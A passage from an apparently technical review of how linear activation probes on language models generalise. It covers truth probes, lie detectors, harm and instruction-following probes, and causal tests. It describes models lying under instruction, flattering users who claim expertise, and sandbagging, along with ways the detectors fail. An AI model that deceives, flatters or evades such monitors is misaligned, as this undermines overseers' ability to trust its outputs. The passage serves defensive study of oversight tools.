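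When researchers lack matched data, they sometimes try to subtract the cue from the activations. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They probed Qwen3 14B on 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, each for a different kind of reasoning, and the probe identified the kind with 100% accuracy. They then predicted each activation from the problem's benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, almost exactly chance.

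Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only format, but their experiment cannot support this because each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark. Subtracting everything the benchmark's name predicts leaves all three groups with about the same average activation, so a linear probe would find almost nothing even if the model represented the kind of reasoning perfectly. In the numbered-list example, subtracting the average activation for each format would also erase the harm coordinate's signal.

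They acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and leave for future work a milder version that would subtract only the option count and length. The probe remained nearly perfect when they compared only the two benchmarks with four answer options, so the number of options does not fully explain its performance. A causal test also found no clear effect of the probe's directions on reasoning, but it used at most 15 problems.

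The study shows that the original 100% was uninformative, because a probe trained to predict the benchmark also reached 100%. No analysis of these data could separate the kind of reasoning from the benchmark. Settling the question requires data with different kinds of reasoning within one benchmark, or the same kind in several formats.

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy for cues that overlap with the label. Its encoding probe reverses the usual direction by reconstructing activations from a set of known features, which lets researchers compare how much each feature contributes. This can help when two features are correlated, but if they always occur together, their contributions can't be separated.

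### Truth probes on negated statements

Truth probes have been tested on unfamiliar data more than most other probes. In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann reported that earlier truth classifiers failed on negated versions of their training statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that this kind of failure depends on the layer. They trained linear probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were nearly perfect on the first kind, but their AUROC on the second was close to 0. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds.

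Two directions, which Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024, explain the reversal. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything else, the activation is

x = t g + t p a

Here g is a general truth direction, and a is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. In affirmative training data p is always 1, so the class means differ by 2(g + a), and the probe cannot tell the two directions apart. On negated statements the means differ by 2(g − a). If g and a are perpendicular, the gap between the average scores of true and false statements is proportional to

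‖g‖² − ‖a‖²

The probe therefore gives reversed answers wherever a is longer than g. At layer 7, Poulis and colleagues found that the direction that flips explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more.

Using a middle layer and including negated statements in training addresses this failure fairly well. *The Geometry of Truth* found in 2023 that training on statements and their opposites improved transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the model matters more than the type of probe, but it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is far too low a threshold for a detector.

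Harder statements remain a problem for probes. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on these scored 0.82, but one trained on a two-city version scored 0.57. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three. The model may not have computed the answer by the last token, in which case the probe had no truth signal to read. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, so their results don't show whether the probe failed or the model had not computed the answer.

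### New kinds of truth and falsehood

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well probes transfer between five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on two further datasets. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, a prompt asked for dishonest statements, and the paper labelled true statements as lies because they violated the user's expectations.

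The second result depends on that unusual definition, since a probe that correctly detected factual truth would also fail. The first result is harder to dismiss because the honest and dishonest examples came in pairs that shared a question and user biography, and differed only in the answer the user preferred and the answer the model gave.

A probe trained on all the datasets together performed about as well on each as a probe trained on that dataset alone. One direction can therefore cover all these cases, and the earlier probes failed because their training data did not lead them to it. This doesn't show that the joint probe would work on another kind of lie, because every kind in the test data was also in the training data.

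Ying and colleagues also predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from the similarity between two probes' directions, weighted by the covariance of the test activations. But the calculation requires a probe already trained on the new domain, so it is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

When a model plays a character, what the character believes can differ from what is true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. They call for training data in which truth does not coincide with other concepts. Better data would not settle whether a conspiracy theorist's sincere claim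 should count as a lie, one of the labelling problems described earlier.

### From synthetic text to real conversations

Researchers train many probes on conversations written by a language model, because real examples of the behaviour are scarce. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied how well this works for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Four language models wrote the training data, and the tests used 6,462 conversations from 14 other datasets. All the probes used softmax pooling.

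Checkervarty also trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds covered by the same concept. The last two columns give the median AUROC for these tests.

| Concept | Synthetic examples before gains level off | Transfer, synthetic data | Transfer, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 110 to 170 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | Mostly 110 to 350 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
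| Instruction followed | 350 or more | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Any single kind of conversation was similarly hard to learn under each concept, and probes made half their total gain after about 7 to 11 synthetic examples of the same kind as the test. The concepts differed in how much examples of one kind helped with the others. For high stakes, they helped a lot. But a model can fail to follow an instruction by refusing it, embellishing a story or contradicting a document, and examples of one failure help little in recognising another, so the training set for a concept like this needs examples of every kind.

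An operator can measure this transfer using only synthetic data, as Checkervarty recommends. This measurement ranks the three concepts correctly, but its scores are 0.11 to 0.21 higher than those on real data, so they are not a reliable estimate of real performance.

The generator also needs information about real traffic. When it was given only a general description of the concept, probes for instruction-following averaged 0.71 after 590 examples, while probes trained on the test datasets reached 0.98 in cross-validation. Even the synthetic-data results depended on some real examples, because Checkervarty used labelled conversations from the same sources to decide when to stop training.

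Probes trained on synthetic reasoning may give little advance warning of a model's decisions when applied to its own reasoning. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trained probes on synthetic reasoning about dilemmas and tested them on 35 of the model's own runs. The probes could not predict the eventual decision before the reasoning began, but they could track it as it took shape in the reasoning. The writer of the synthetic text had seen excerpts of the model's real reasoning, so the text was closer to the model's own than an operator could always manage.

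Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, that were told to lie. The detectors worked better on more capable models. But the results on trained lies described earlier were poor, so success at detecting instructed lies is still weak evidence that a detector will catch behaviour a model learned in training.

### New prompts, languages and model versions

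Changing the prompt can change the direction a probe needs. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and retrained their probes. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones in many layers, and the old probes lost much of their accuracy in some of those layers. However, probes trained with the question transferred better from arithmetic to facts. An operator who changes a system prompt should therefore retest the probe, even if the model's weights have not changed.

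Rewording or translating text can weaken the signal that a probe detects. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, negated them, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They retrained the probes on each altered version, so a drop in performance could not be due to a probe direction transferring badly. On Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC started at 0.96 or higher on simple statements and fell as the text became less predictable to the model.

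Performance declined at nearly the same rate for the linear probe and a three-layer network, so a more flexible classifier did not help. It declined faster when the model was asked directly. The decline also appeared on questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so missing knowledge does not seem to explain it. This failure is worse for a detector than a spurious cue, because labelling more of the new text cannot restore a signal that the activations no longer contain in usable form.

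There is less evidence about moving a probe between versions of a model. Ying and colleagues trained separate probes on base and chat versions of Llama, but did not apply a probe from one version to the other. *Representational Effective Theory* does not include that test either. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes for other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on the flattering answers in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version. Further training had changed how the two kinds of falsehood related to each other, so a training set that is broad enough for one version may be too narrow for the next.

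These changes can all happen by accident, and so can the increases in text length that make some pooling rules fail. Probes can also fail when someone deliberately manipulates a model's inputs or training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found its probes vulnerable to adversarial behaviour.

### Information the model may not use

A probe can detect information that has no effect on what the model does. Researchers test for an effect by removing the information from the activations and checking whether the output changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran this test with a truth probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

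Tiwari and colleagues used an SAE with 16,384 latents to break the probe's direction w into parts. They ranked the latents once by |w·d_j|, the size of the overlap between w and latent j's direction d_j, and once by how strongly a small change in each latent would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give less than one. The researchers then subtracted different sets of latents from the activation and counted how many answers flipped.

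| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 latents chosen by both overlap and activity | 17.6% |
| 16 latents high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 latents with the largest overlap | 6% to 7% |
| 16 random latents | Under 1% |

The paper's title overstates its result. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model uses that direction to some extent. The paper shows, more narrowly, that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which latents matter. A latent adds z_j(w·d_j) to the probe's score, where z_j is its activation and w·d_j is its overlap with the probe. A latent with an overlap of 2 and an activation of 0.1 adds only 0.2, while one with an overlap of 0.5 and an activation of 4 adds 2. Ranking by overlap alone would still put the first latent higher.

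Latents can also affect which word a model chooses without making it more truthful. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 latents high in both rankings, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False", only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

One study left logistic regression out of its main analysis because the weights were too unstable to interpret. Training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher under every penalty, but the top 30 latents under a strong penalty and the top 30 under no penalty had only about 4 in common. Probes with similar training accuracy can therefore rely on different features, and they may fail on different inputs.

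### Tracing where a probe's score comes from

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trace a probe's score back through the model. They replace the feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a block's output instead of reconstructing its input. This lets them follow each sparse feature's contribution through linear steps. Earlier work traced the next token's score, whereas they start from the probe's score, w·x, and compare the features found by the two traces.

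For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, removing the features found only in the probe's trace cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the token's trace left the score at 101.8 and changed the token every time. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features also changed 25% of tokens. On Llama 3.2 1B, removing the probe's features left the truthfulness score unchanged, which does not fit Palit and colleagues' claim that the effects were consistent across both models.

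The next token is also a narrow measure of what information a model uses. A model that detects toxicity in a quotation within a harassment report may produce the same next word as it would have otherwise, then use that information later in its reply.

The shape of the trace predicted a probe's accuracy at a given layer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A labelled validation set measures that accuracy directly and with far less work. The trace is more useful for finding out why a probe gave a particular text a high score, which could expose a spurious cue.

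### When causal use matters to a detector

A detector can work well using information that the model ignores, because its score only has to correlate with the label on the texts it is used on. In the harassment report, a toxicity probe would give a high score even though the model's reply was harmless. That score would be correct if the operator were looking for toxic prompts, but a false alarm if they were looking for toxic replies.

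Causal evidence matters more if the operator wants to predict what the model will do next, or to change it by editing activations. Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced performance. Information the model doesn't use might also shift during further training without any visible change in behaviour, so the operator would have no warning that the probe had stopped working.

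A detector can pass a causal test and still rely on a spurious cue. For example, if numbered lists influenced how a model replies, a probe that had learned to detect lists would pass the test but fail once harmless prompts contained lists.
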